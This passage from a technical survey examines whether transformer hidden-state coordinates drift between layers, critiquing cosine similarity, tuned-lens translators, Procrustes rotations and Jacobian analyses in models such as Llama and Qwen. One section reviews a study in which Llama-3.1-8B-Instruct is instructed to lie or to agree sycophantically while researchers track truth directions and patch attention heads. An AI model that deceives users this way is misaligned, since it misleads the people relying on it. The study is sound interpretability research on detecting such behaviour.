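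Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, recorded Llama 3.1 8B's hidden state at the last token of 1,000 WikiText-2 samples, before each attention block and each feed-forward block. The raw cosine similarity between successive states rose with depth, and attention blocks changed the direction less than feed-forward blocks did. The distance between successive states also grew, most steeply in the last third of the model. The cosine could rise while the updates got longer because the hidden state itself had grown, so a high cosine in late layers does not mean that those layers make smaller updates in absolute terms.

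They also correlated each coordinate's values at successive points across the samples. The correlations were above 0.8 in the earliest layers and increased from there. A correlation subtracts the mean of each coordinate, so a constant offset cannot inflate it. High correlations are therefore better evidence than a high raw cosine that coordinates keep their content, but they do not rule out drift. If all coordinates are uncorrelated and have the same variance, a rotation of 37° in every plane still gives a correlation of 0.8.

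*Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports per-token cosine similarity for all pairs of layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, early layers differ clearly from one another and later layers are more alike. In LLaDA-8B, a language model that generates text by filling in masked tokens, early layers are almost identical even when they are more than 15 layers apart. Removing LLaDA's largest outlier dimension eliminates much of that similarity, while removing an outlier dimension from Llama barely changes the result.

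Shao, Wang and Fang (2026), in *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, found cosines above 0.95 between adjacent late layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, in one case across layers 23–28. They measured hidden states at the last token of logic and maths problems and do not mention centring them. A cosine of 0.95 still allows the hidden state to turn by about 18° from one layer to the next, which takes a perpendicular update about a third as long as the state. Five such turns in the same plane would add up to about 90°.

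### The mean that all tokens share

A raw cosine can be high for a reason unrelated to the token. Hidden states at a layer are usually anisotropic, meaning that they do not scatter evenly around zero but lie off to one side, so even unrelated tokens point in similar directions. We can write a hidden state as $h = \mu + e$, where $\mu$ is the layer's mean and $e$ is specific to the token and averages zero. If hidden states have similar lengths and tokens are unrelated, the average cosine between two tokens at the same layer is about

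$$a = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert e\rVert^2}$$

which is the share of the squared length that the mean accounts for. If two layers have the same mean and the same $a$, the raw cosine between them is approximately

$$C_{\text{raw}} \approx a + (1-a)\,C_{\text{centred}}$$

For example, a hidden state might have a constant part of length 10 and a perpendicular part of length 1 that carries the prediction. If the later layers move the second part to a direction orthogonal to both and leave the constant part alone, the raw cosine is $100/101$, or about 0.99, while the centred cosine is 0. The raw cosine stays close to 1 even though everything that distinguished one token from another has changed direction.

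The size of this effect varies between models. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports that the last hidden states of different prompts have an average cosine of around 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model and around 0.8 in a Pythia model, with little change across layers. If the mean hidden state keeps its direction from layer to layer, two layers of the Pythia model could have a raw cosine of about 0.8 even if no token-specific content were preserved between them, compared with about 0.2 for the other two models. Raw cosines are therefore hard to compare across model families.

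The mean's share of the squared length can also depend on depth. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measures the average hidden state of each token type and how far these averages lie from their overall mean. In GPT-2, the length of the overall mean grows from 35 to 379 across the layers. The typical distance from it is about 0.8 times its length in early and middle layers, but only 0.3 times at the last layer. By the formula above, the mean's share therefore rises from roughly 0.61 to 0.92. In the deeper layers of Gemma-2, the distance is 0.6 to 0.7 times the length, which gives a share of about 0.7. The hidden states of individual tokens vary more than these averages, so the mean's share is lower for them.

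Averaging hidden states over a text before taking the cosine makes the problem worse. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) notes that averaging over $n$ tokens leaves the mean unchanged but shrinks the token-specific part by a factor of $\sqrt n$ if tokens are independent. If the mean accounts for half the squared length of a single token's state, it accounts for 99% of the squared length of the average over 100 tokens.

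The mean that hidden states share often carries little information about the text. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) averaged the hidden states of GPT-2 XL at layer 29 over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, and decoded each average through the vocabulary. All three averages gave the same top five words, including "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After they subtracted the mean over general training text, the fantasy vector gave "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical", and the other two vectors also gave words that fitted their genres.

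Centred cosine similarity, however, does not detect a shift in the mean between layers, which is one kind of drift. A study of drift should therefore report both the raw and centred versions.

Lawson and colleagues used the centred version for Pythia and other models on 10 million tokens from the Pile, leaving out special tokens such as the end-of-sentence marker. Centring removes the shared mean. They said they centred because the hidden states grow in length, but cosine similarity already doesn't depend on length. The average cosine similarity between adjacent layers was higher in larger models, as they had expected.

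Larger models also tend to have more layers, and this alone could produce the trend. If every layer adds an update of the same length, perpendicular to all earlier updates, and the initial embedding is negligible, the cosine similarity between layers $\ell$ and $\ell+1$ is $\sqrt{\ell/(\ell+1)}$. The average would then be 0.84 in a six-layer model like Pythia-70m and 0.94 in a 24-layer model like Pythia-1.4b, even if both represented information in the same way.

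Lawson and colleagues treat the cosine as an approximate measure of how much information a layer preserves, where 1 means that the information at a token is unchanged and 0 means that the two states are orthogonal. A centred cosine of 1 at every token means that the token-specific part has changed only in length. But a cosine near 0 does not show that information has been lost, because a very long perpendicular update also produces a cosine near 0 and leaves the old content intact.

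### The cosine between an update and the stream

Studies of how models use their depth often report a different quantity, the cosine between a layer's update $F_\ell(h_\ell)$ and its input hidden state $h_\ell$. This cosine can be near zero even when the layer's input and output are almost parallel. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) interpret a value of zero as writing a new feature, a negative value as erasing existing features and a positive value as strengthening them.

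If $c$ is this cosine and $r$ the relative length of the update, the adjacent cosine is

$$\cos(h,\,h+f) = \frac{1+rc}{\sqrt{1+2rc+r^2}}$$

With $r = 0.2$, the adjacent cosine is 0.982 for $c = -0.5$, 0.981 for $c = 0$ and 0.988 for $c = 0.5$. It is nearly the same for a layer that erases part of the hidden state ($c = -0.5$) as for one that strengthens it ($c = 0.5$), although the first shortens the hidden state by 8% and the second lengthens it by 11%.

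Csordás and colleagues measured $c$ in Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. It was near zero in the first layer, then mostly positive, then mostly negative through the rest of the first half. Around the middle it turned sharply positive. The relative length of the updates dropped at the same depth and rose again only in the last few layers. They found much smaller contributions in the second half of Qwen 3 models too. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) omits the first quarter of the layers and the final layer from its plots of similar measurements because the first few layers and the last one make much larger updates than the others.

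Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated the analysis on Qwen-2.5 models. For each layer, they averaged the values of $c$ for the whole layer, its attention block and its feed-forward block, then found the layer where this average turns from negative to positive. They call this layer the effective depth, a term Gahtan and colleagues define differently. The table gives the effective depth of four base models on everyday sentence completion (HellaSwag), GSM8K and competition maths (AIME24).

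| Model | Layers | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 16 | 11 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 43 | 46 | 46 |

Apart from the 7B model on GSM8K, the change comes at 58–73% of the depth. Direct decoding begins to work later than this. On GSM8K, the logit lens's divergence from the final prediction fell below half its maximum at 82–91% of the depth in these four models.

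The sign of $c$ gives a little information about drift. A rotation that turns every hidden state by an angle $\theta$ has to remove part of the old state, so its update has $c = -\sin(\theta/2)$, or −0.25 for 29°. The negative values in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B are compatible with rotation, but equally with layers that only delete content. The positive values in the second half rule out a pure rotation there, because an update with positive $c$ always makes the hidden state longer.

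Csordás and colleagues note that if a layer writes a new feature while erasing or strengthening another, the new feature does not show up in the cosine. They also caution that models probably store many features in overlapping directions, which makes the cosine harder to interpret. The shared mean is a further problem because the values they report are uncentred. Suppose a hidden state has a constant part of length 10 and a perpendicular token-specific part of length 1. A layer that deletes the token-specific part and adds 1 to the constant part has a $c$ of 0.63. Their scheme would classify this as strengthening existing features, even though the layer has erased everything specific to the token.

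### From similarity to redundancy

Shao and colleagues call the late layers with adjacent cosines above 0.95 "idle" because, they argue, these layers add little new information. Pruning methods, which delete layers to make a model smaller and faster, rely on similar reasoning. For example, *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (2026) uses the cosines between all pairs of layers to group similar layers, then first selects at most one layer from each group to remove.

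Inferring redundancy from similarity requires an assumption about the layers that follow. *Skip-It?* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, distinguishes three kinds of redundancy: geometric (two hidden states are close), functional (the layer's contribution to the task is negligible) and informational (the earlier state almost determines the later one). It derives functional and informational redundancy from geometric redundancy only under additional assumptions, and notes that a small change in representation does not guarantee a small change in performance.

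Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, prove that for any dataset of distinct inputs, one can construct a transformer with perfect accuracy that gets every answer wrong if the layer with the highest input–output cosine similarity is removed. That similarity can be arbitrarily close to 1. In their construction, the layer makes a tiny change that later layers amplify, while other layers make large changes in dimensions that do not affect the answer.

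Something similar happens in trained models. Layer 16 of OLMo barely changes the direction of its input, but removing it lowered accuracy by 66% on average over ten datasets. Across the 28 middle layers of three models, the correlation between a layer's cosine and the effect of removing it had a magnitude of 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo. Hinostroza and colleagues left out the first and last two layers, which are obviously important. Including them would probably have made the cosine look like a better predictor.

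They also report that the cosine put a layer at the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. A random ranking of 28 layers would be wrong in 96.4% of cases, and even a good measure would often miss by a place or two, so their figure of 53.6% for substantial errors is more informative. The importance of a layer also depends on the task. Without layer 14, OLMo lost about 41% of its accuracy on one set of maths problems and about 1% on a set of coding problems, whereas the cosines were similar across datasets.

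Pruning layers by cosine similarity often preserves general performance, as Hinostroza and colleagues acknowledge, so layers with high cosine similarity are reasonable first candidates for removal. But high similarity is weak evidence that a layer does nothing. Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B had little effect on the updates of later layers, yet layers in the second half mattered as much as earlier ones for the prediction at the current token.

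For drift, a high centred cosine supports a limited conclusion. If the average adjacent value is 0.98, the layer has not turned the token-specific part of the typical hidden state by much more than 11°, which excludes a large rotation of the whole state at that layer. It does not exclude the complete relocation of a small part. If a layer moves a feature with a share $s$ of the squared length to an unused perpendicular direction, the cosine is

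$$\cos(h,h') = 1-s$$

A cosine similarity of 0.98 between consecutive layers allows each layer to move 2% of the hidden state's squared length into new directions. If fifty layers each moved a different 2%, nothing would remain in its original direction. Cosine similarity also weights features by their length in the hidden state, so a short feature can change with no visible effect on the cosine, even if that feature determines the next word.

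## Which directions change from layer to layer

A high cosine similarity between two layers does not show which part of the hidden state changed, so several recent studies examine which directions change as well as how much.

### Singular directions of a translator

A translator's departure from the identity has a singular value decomposition:

$$A-I=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i\,w_i v_i^\top$$

The $v_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the $w_i$. The singular values $\sigma_i$ are non-negative and run from largest to smallest. For each $i$, the translator multiplies the hidden state's component along $v_i$ by $\sigma_i$ and adds the result along $w_i$. The correction therefore takes its input from the right singular directions $v_i$ and changes the hidden state along the left singular directions $w_i$. The squares of the $\sigma_i$ add up to the squared Frobenius norm, and $\sigma_1$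 is the spectral norm.

In the France example, where the later layers compute "Paris" from "France", the translator was $I+3pu^\top$. Subtracting the identity leaves a matrix whose only nonzero singular value is 3, with right direction $u$ and left direction $p$. If the layers instead moved the feature from $u$ to $p$, the translator would be $I+(p-u)u^\top$. The singular value would then be 1.4 and the right direction would still be $u$, but the left direction would include a component along $-u$ that removes the old copy. We therefore need the left directions as well as the right ones to tell relocation from computation in such simple cases.

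Some maps have no leading directions. If $A$ rotates every vector by 29°, all the singular values of $A-I$ equal 0.50, and any set of perpendicular directions can serve as the $v_i$. For a random rotation, the largest tenth of the singular values accounts for only about 20% of the squared Frobenius norm.

Trained translators reportedly need far fewer directions. LoRA-Lens (Trimigno, Lombardo and Cagnoni, 2026) restricts $A-I$ to a low rank $r$ by writing it as the product of a $d\times r$ and an $r\times d$ matrix. The later paper *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) reports that LoRA-Lens matches the full translator's fidelity with a small rank, but gives the range as 3–6% of $d$ in one place and 3–10% in another. At $d = 5120$, 3% is 154 directions.

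The coordinates may change along more than 154 directions. Fidelity depends only on the predictions, so a low-rank translator can have high fidelity while leaving a rotation of the whole space mostly uncorrected, as long as it corrects the few directions that matter for the output.

### Readout subspaces in Qwen2.5 and OLMo2

Lombardo and colleagues trained full translators for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used the tuned-lens code and a 226-million-token sample of the public text dataset SlimPajama, but replaced the original optimiser with AdamW. They trained for 500 steps of 262,144 tokens, or about 131 million tokens in total, twice as many as in the original recipe.

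For each layer, they keep the top $k$ right singular directions of $A-I$ and call the space these span the predictive readout subspace. They compare the subspaces of adjacent layers through principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest that remains among vectors perpendicular to those already chosen. Two planes in ordinary three-dimensional space always share a line, for example, so their first principal angle is 0 and their second is the tilt between them. Readout subspace similarity is the average cosine of these angles:

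$$\mathrm{RSS}_\ell=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{r=1}^{k}\cos\theta_r$$

The similarity is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Unrelated subspaces score above 0 because large subspaces of the same space have to overlap. In a wide residual stream, two random subspaces have an expected similarity of about 0.08 when $k$ is 1% of $d$, 0.19 at 5%, 0.33 at 15% and 0.64 at 50%.

Readout subspace similarity does not depend on the size of $A-I$. If two neighbouring layers have corrections along the same directions, their similarity is 1 even if one correction is 100 times as large as the other. So the measure shows whether neighbouring translators take their input from the same directions, but not how close a layer is to the final coordinates. It also leaves out the left singular directions, which were the only ones that separated moving a feature from computing with it in the France example.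 The similarity can still depend on a translator's arbitrary scale. Doubling $A$ does not change the predictions, but it can change the singular directions of the correction because $2A-I$ is not a multiple of $A-I$.

In all eight models, similarity rises over the first layers, stays nearly level for most of the depth and falls towards the output. Lombardo and colleagues divide this curve into three ranges, which on average cover 19.8%, 59.0% and 21.2% of the layers (standard deviations 6.9, 12.4 and 8.6 percentage points). The boundaries hardly move when $k$ varies between 1% and 50% of $d$.

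The method for locating the boundaries may make the three ranges look more distinct than they are. It splits the network at its midpoint, draws a straight line between the two ends of the curve in each half, and puts a boundary at the layer where the curve is farthest from the line. It therefore always finds one boundary in each half, even on a smooth arch that has none. A parabola would give ranges of 25%, 50% and 25%, and a flatter, fourth-power arch would give 18.5%, 63% and 18.5%. The measured averages lie between these two sets of values.

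Comparing small and large models gives better evidence for real boundaries. If the curve merely stretched with depth, each range would keep its share of the layers. But in Qwen2.5, the last range has about the same number of layers at every model size, and the first grows by only 0.11 layers for each layer added. In OLMo2, the last range grows by 0.11 layers for each layer added and the first by 0.26, so only the last clearly departs from proportional growth. The average percentages are a poor guide to any particular model because the outer ranges take up a smaller share of a deeper network.

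Lombardo and colleagues interpret the middle range as the model choosing between candidate words within a stable subspace, and the fall at the end as this subspace turning towards the unembedding. They acknowledge that the evidence is correlational. The fall could also occur because translators near the output have less to correct. As $A-I$ shrinks, small random variations in training have more influence on its singular directions, so two adjacent translators close to the identity could have low similarity even though the coordinates at both layers match the final ones. Plotting the size of $A-I$ alongside the similarity would help distinguish these explanations.

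### The influence of activation variance

A translator's leading directions may also reflect where the hidden states vary most. In the earlier simplified example of plain gradient descent, 250 steps made the whole correction along a direction with variance 100, but only 2.5% of it along one with variance 0.01. If both directions needed equally large corrections, the second's singular value would be only 2.5% of the first's. The singular value decomposition would then rank the directions by variance, although the correct map changes both equally.

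AdamW divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. This weakens the effect for variance along single coordinates, but does not fully remove it for directions that combine many coordinates. Lombardo and colleagues do not control for activation variance. They conclude that the subspaces reflect real properties of the model because training and validation losses nearly agree at every layer. That agreement rules out overfitting but not an effect of variance, because held-out text has nearly the same covariance as the training text and would favour the same high-variance directions.

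This could affect the curve's shape. Adjacent middle layers share most of their high-variance directions because the residual stream carries them forward, which would keep readout similarity high in those layers. Belrose and colleagues found that the final layer's covariance often differs sharply from that of earlier layers, which would lower readout similarity at the end. A suitable baseline would be the same similarity computed for the top $k$ principal directions of the hidden states, without using the translators. If this baseline also rose, levelled off and fell at the same layers, the translators would have added little to what the hidden states already show.

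Directions that reflect the variance of the hidden states capture a real property of the model, but they don't show which directions changed between a layer and the output.

### Fitting a rotation between two layers

Orthogonal Procrustes, the method behind several results above, compares hidden states directly and so involves no training. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the centred hidden states of the same tokens at two layers, with one row per token. The method finds the orthogonal matrix $R$ that makes $\lVert XR-Y\rVert_F$ as small as possible. If $X^\top Y$ has the singular value decomposition $USV^\top$, the answer is $R=UV^\top$, and the squared error that remains is

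$$\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\operatorname{tr}(S)$$

This remainder is the part of the change that no rotation can reproduce.

Procrustes separates rotation from new information better than cosine similarity does. If a layer adds content $n$ that is uncorrelated with $h$, then $X^\top Y$ is proportional to the covariance matrix of $h$, so the best rotation is the identity and all of $n$ ends up in the remainder.

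The fit does not separate rotation from computation that depends linearly on $h$. In the France example, with equal variances in all directions, the fitted rotation turns the plane of $u$ and $p$ by 56°, even though "France" stays along $u$. An uneven stretch can also produce a fitted rotation. If two coordinates have variances of 100 and 1, and a layer doubles lengths along the diagonal between them, the fitted rotation is 18°.

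Bhattacharya and Kolli (2026), in *An Analysis of Residual-Stream Geometry Across Transformer Depth*, applied the method to every pair of adjacent layers in six instruction-tuned models as they wrote code or translated. The hidden states moved farthest in the early and late layers and least in the middle third. The size of the fitted rotation was nearly constant across depth, while the remainder varied and was largest at the final transition. They present these as descriptive regularities, not causal explanations.

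The constant rotation size may not describe the models at all. Oskin, Bhattacharya and Kolli caution that their values may be close to $\sqrt{2d}$, the distance of a random rotation from the identity. Using too few tokens can cause this. With 1,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions, the data leave at least 3,096 dimensions of the rotation undetermined. If the software fills these in arbitrarily, they alone contribute a distance of about 79 at every layer, compared with 90.5 for a fully random rotation. The remainder does not depend on how the software fills them in, so its peak at the final transition is more informative. That peak is consistent with the sharp change in covariance that Belrose and colleagues found at the same place.

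Oskin fitted his rotations to about 250,000 hidden states in 768 dimensions, which is enough data to determine them. He found that rotation accounts for only about a third of the change over his two spans of layers. To see whether any individual tokens were exceptions, he fitted a separate rotation for each of 44 common token types, using 704,512 positions in each model. Even the best candidates, mostly function words and punctuation, had an average rotation share of only 0.20, and the highest value in any model was 0.50.

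How can this be compatible with his other finding, that concept directions turn together by about 29° per layer? Oskin describes a layer by the best linear approximation to its update, so that $h' \approx (I+K)h$ for centred states. The rotation that he reports is the orthogonal factor of $I+K$, meaning what is left after removing a symmetric stretch. Any matrix $K$ splits into a symmetric part, which stretches, and an antisymmetric part, which to a first approximation turns:

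$$K=\tfrac12(K+K^\top)+\tfrac12(K-K^\top)$$

He measured an antisymmetric share of 0.675–0.687, compared with 0.7064 for a random matrix. Although he calls them shares of the energy, these figures must be shares of the norm, because a random matrix has half its squared norm in the antisymmetric part.

If a layer only rotated every vector by 29°, the antisymmetric share would be $\cos(14.5°)$, or 0.97. If it computed a new feature along $p$ from an old one along $u$, as in the France example, the share would be 0.71, close to what Oskin measured. The 29° is therefore the rotational part of a map that does much else, and layers that only added newly computed features would also produce such a part. The result is weak evidence that the coordinates themselves rotate.

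*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) uses Procrustes to remove changes of coordinates between layers before studying logical deduction. It fits an orthogonal matrix from each layer to a chosen target layer on training examples, then applies the matrix to new examples. The remaining differences are supposed to show the model's progress through a deduction. The method relies on deduction being non-linear, because the fitted matrix can absorb a deductive step that depends linearly on the hidden state.

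### Eigenvalues of layer Jacobians

A layer's Jacobian describes how its output responds to a small change in its input:

$$G_\ell=\frac{\partial h_{\ell+1}}{\partial h_\ell}=I+\frac{\partial F_\ell}{\partial h_\ell}$$

The Jacobian lens uses derivatives of the final hidden state, whereas $G_\ell$ covers a single layer. Fernando and Guitchounts, whose 2026 study provided the evidence on early rotation above, computed $G_\ell$ exactly for 1,000 WikiText-2 samples in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B.

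About 98% of the eigenvalues of the averaged Jacobians were complex. A complex pair $a\pm bi$ corresponds to a plane in which the matrix scales by $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ and rotates by an angle whose tangent is $b/a$. Fernando and Guitchounts take the high proportion of complex eigenvalues as a sign that models route information through rotation at every depth. However, a random real $4{,}096\times4{,}096$ matrix has only about 51 real eigenvalues, so nearly 99% of its eigenvalues are complex too. Complex eigenvalues also don't necessarily mean much rotation, since the pair $1\pm0.01i$ rotates by only about half a degree.

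Their case for a change with depth rests on two other measures. Self-alignment is the overlap between the 64 input directions that a layer amplifies most and the 64 output directions where the amplified signals end up. It is 1 for a symmetric matrix that only stretches, and about 0.016 if the two sets are unrelated. In Llama it rose from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29. The Henrici departure measures how far a matrix is from being normal, which means from having perpendicular eigenvectors:

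$$\delta(G)=\frac{\sqrt{\lVert G\rVert_F^2-\sum_i|\lambda_i|^2}}{\lVert G\rVert_F}$$

It fell from 0.91 to 0.47 over the same layers.

The early layers of Llama amplify some directions enormously and map them to different ones, although Fernando and Guitchounts call early layers "near-pure rotators". They report a Henrici departure of about 0.9 for these layers and a condition number (the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest) of about a million. Every rotation matrix is normal, so its departure is 0, and its condition number is 1. In the France computation, the departure within the plane of $u$ and $p$ is also high, at 0.90, yet both eigenvalues are 1 and nothing rotates. The evidence for large rotations early in a model is therefore weaker than the term "near-pure rotators" suggests.

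The late layers look nearly symmetric because the skip connection adds the identity to each layer's Jacobian. When Fernando and Guitchounts subtracted the identity, self-alignment stayed below about 0.20 at every depth, so the layers' own computation is not symmetric. The ratio of $\lVert G-I\rVert_F$ to $\lVert G\rVert_F$ fell from 0.963 to 0.518 with depth, which means the identity makes up more of the matrix in later layers. These results support the identity as the explanation for the rising symmetry, although Fernando and Guitchounts say they rule it out.

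We can convert these ratios into the normalised distance used for translators. If $G-I$ has a trace near zero, $\lVert G-I\rVert_F/\sqrt d$ falls from about 3.6 to 0.6. A random rotation has a distance of 1.41, and a 29° rotation has a distance of 0.50. A single early layer's response can be much farther from the identity than a random rotation because it also stretches vectors.

Training produces part of this pattern. In OLMo before training, the average self-alignment was 0.64 in the early layers, 0.95 in the middle ones and 0.98 in the late ones. By the end of training it had fallen to 0.43, 0.65 and 0.86, with the largest drop in the middle layers.

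Multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers shows which changes at an early layer affect the final hidden state. The product across all of Llama's layers has an effective rank of 6.7, which counts directions weighted by their squared singular values. This low value means that a few directions have a much larger effect than the rest. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that only about seven of 4,096 input directions survive to the end, but effective rank doesn't show that the others are lost. If a map amplified one direction 1,000-fold and passed on the other 4,095 unchanged, its effective rank would be 1.06 although nothing had been lost.

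The eigenvectors of a Jacobian can also show which directions a layer reverses. For a small change $\Delta$ from the previous layer, with $B=\partial F_\ell/\partial h_\ell$, the response along $\Delta$ itself is

$$\Delta^\top B\,\Delta=\Delta^\top\,\tfrac12(B+B^\top)\,\Delta$$

because the antisymmetric part cancels. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* therefore takes the eigenvectors of the symmetric part. A negative eigenvalue marks a direction in which the layer partly undoes the previous layer's change, and a positive one marks a direction that it reinforces. The method says nothing about turning, since turning belongs to the part that cancels.

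### When a concept's direction turns

Most people who study drift care about particular features, such as whether a text is formal or whether a statement is true. Researchers usually find a feature's direction by averaging the hidden states over texts that have the feature, doing the same for texts that lack it, and taking the difference $\delta$ between the two averages. They can repeat this at every layer and compare the directions.

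Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, measured how the directions of 17 concepts change across layers in 29 models, using contrasting pairs of sentences. For each concept, he measured how well each layer separates the two groups of sentences and divided the network into regions at the low points between peaks of separation. He then compared the concept's direction at the first and last layers of a region. Across all 493 combinations of concept and model, the average cosine was 0.285, equivalent to an angle of about 73°. Estimation noise cannot explain this, since Henry puts the noise floor at 0.970.

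The directions remain partly related, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.01. Henry takes absolute values throughout, so a complete reversal would count as no change. He found that directions keep turning after a region ends. At the 598 boundaries where another layer follows, the average cosine across that single step was 0.828, or about 34°. He did not measure whether the direction at the end of a region persists to the output, so his figures do not show how far a concept is from the final coordinates.

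A concept direction can turn even if the coordinate system stays fixed. Let $f$ be the total update that the layers of a region add. The new direction is

$$\delta'=\delta+\mathbb{E}[f\mid\text{concept present}]-\mathbb{E}[f\mid\text{concept absent}]$$

An early layer might separate formal from informal sentences by their vocabulary, such as "commence" and "start". Later layers might add a prediction of the likely next words, which also differ between the two groups. The measured direction then turns towards the prediction, although the information about vocabulary stays where it was. Adding a difference perpendicular to $\delta$ and about 3.4 times as long gives a cosine of 0.285, even though no feature has moved. Stretching the coordinates unevenly also turns the direction. If $\delta$ has equal components along two coordinates and one of them grows tenfold, $\delta$ turns by 39°.

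A simple test would be to keep the direction from the start of a region and apply it at the end. If the hidden states' average difference along that direction is as large as before, the layers have added content. If that difference has vanished, the layers have moved or deleted the old content.

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, studied a case in which changing content is almost certainly the cause. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge statements as true or false, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to lie. At each layer, they computed the direction separating true from false statements under each instruction and compared the two. The directions were nearly parallel in the early layers, became perpendicular in the middle and were almost opposite by the end.

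A change of coordinates cannot produce this result. Both prompts pass through the same layers, so a rotation $Q$ shared by the whole residual stream would turn both directions and leave the cosine between them the same:

$$(Q\delta_{\text{honest}})\cdot(Q\delta_{\text{lying}})=\delta_{\text{honest}}\cdot\delta_{\text{lying}}$$

The model's intended answer gives a simpler explanation. Suppose that the truth of a statement stays along a unit vector $u$ under both instructions, and that later layers add the answer "True" or "False" along a perpendicular direction $a$. An honest model's direction is then $u+ra$ and a lying model's is $u-ra$, where $r$ is the strength of the answer. The cosine between them is

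$$\frac{1-r^2}{1+r^2}$$

As $r$ grows from 0 to 1 to 3, the cosine falls from 1 to 0 to −0.8. The two directions appear to rotate smoothly apart, even though $u$ and $a$ stay fixed.

Yang and colleagues summarise the effect as the largest drop in cosine from any layer in the first half of the network to any layer in the second, which can be at most 2. To test its significance, they shuffled the true and false labels 10,000 times and recomputed the drop each time. They did the same for sycophancy, where the user states a wrong opinion and the system prompt tells the model to agree, and for a spatial task in which the model must say whether an object is on the left or right from another person's point of view. They used hallucination as a control, expecting no rotation.

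| Task | Prompt variants | Average drop in cosine | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 148 | 1.447 | below 0.0001 |
| Spatial perspective | 20 | 1.402 | below 0.0001 |
| Sycophancy | 97 | 1.162 | 0.632 |
| Hallucination (control) | 20 | 0.881 | 0.0003 |

The tests support the claim for lying and spatial perspective, but not for sycophancy, where shuffled labels gave a drop at least as large as the real one 63% of the time. The control was also significant. These results undermine Yang and colleagues' claim that sycophancy shows the rotation and hallucination does not. Part of the problem is that the measure takes the largest drop over many pairs of layers, so noise alone can make it large.

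They also replaced the outputs of selected attention heads in the honest run with averages from the lying run. Replacing a few heads in the middle layers changed both the model's answer and the angle between the directions, while replacing the same number of random heads changed almost nothing. Yang and colleagues conclude that the two effects have a common cause, but do not claim that the rotation causes the lie. This result would also be expected if the late direction mainly represented the answer the model is about to give.

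Showing that the whole coordinate system rotates between layers requires tracking many concepts at once. A common rotation preserves the angle between every pair of concept directions. Henry's 17 concepts give 136 such angles per model, and if these changed between two layers, no single rotation could account for all the individual rotations. In a similar test, a rotation that Oskin fitted only to tokens predicted the new positions of concept directions well. But he tested only small models, and assuming that the directions do not change already predicted them fairly well.

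## Whether the measures predict what the unembedding can read

A direction can rotate a lot between two layers without affecting how well the unembedding reads either of them. To be useful in practice, a measure of distance from the unembedding's coordinates should therefore be large only where decoding the layer directly (the logit lens) fails badly and a pure change of coordinates repairs much of the failure. The second condition matters because the logit lens also fails at layers that have not yet computed the answer, where no change of coordinates can help.

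### The gap between the two lenses

The most direct way to apply the criterion is to compare the predictions of the two lenses. Let $K_I$ be the average KL divergence between the model's final prediction and the logit lens's prediction at some layer, and let $K_A$ be the same quantity for the trained tuned lens. The loss gap is

$$G = K_I - K_A$$

Rescaling the translator does not affect $G$, which is measured in bits or nats and can be compared across layers. Published comparisons mostly use cross-entropy on real text, or its exponential, perplexity. The cross-entropy gap equals $G$ if the model's probabilities match the true probabilities of the next token.

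The gap mixes several things. To separate them, let $K_b$ be the lowest divergence that a constant shift $h+b$ can reach, and $K_Q$ the lowest that a rotation with a shift, $Qh+b$, can reach. Then

$$G = (K_I-K_b) + (K_b-K_Q) + (K_Q-K_A)$$

If training finds the best map of each kind, no bracket is negative, because each kind includes the one before it. The first bracket is the repair from correcting the mean, and the second is the further repair from rotating. The third includes uneven stretching, but also any later computation that a linear map can approximate. In the France example, the gap is positive even though there is no drift.

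The third bracket could be large in real models. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, reports that three quarters of what a layer adds to the residual stream is a fixed linear map of the state it receives. A translator can reproduce much of that linear part.

Which lens to use depends on the question. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* measures how close a hidden state is to one from which the answer can be read directly. It uses the logit lens rather than the tuned lens, because a tuned-lens translator compensates for the processing still to come. By this reasoning, $K_I$ measures closeness to a readable state and $G$ measures how much of the remaining distance an affine map can cover, but neither isolates the change in coordinates.

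Model stitching, which joins the first part of one network to the last part of another through a trained map, has the same problem. Belrose and colleagues describe the tuned lens as stitching a layer directly onto the unembedding. According to *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024), maps trained on the task's loss can make very distant layers look highly similar, and often make a layer look more similar to some other layer than to itself. The paper attributes this to maps that improve performance by producing hidden states unlike any the network normally produces.

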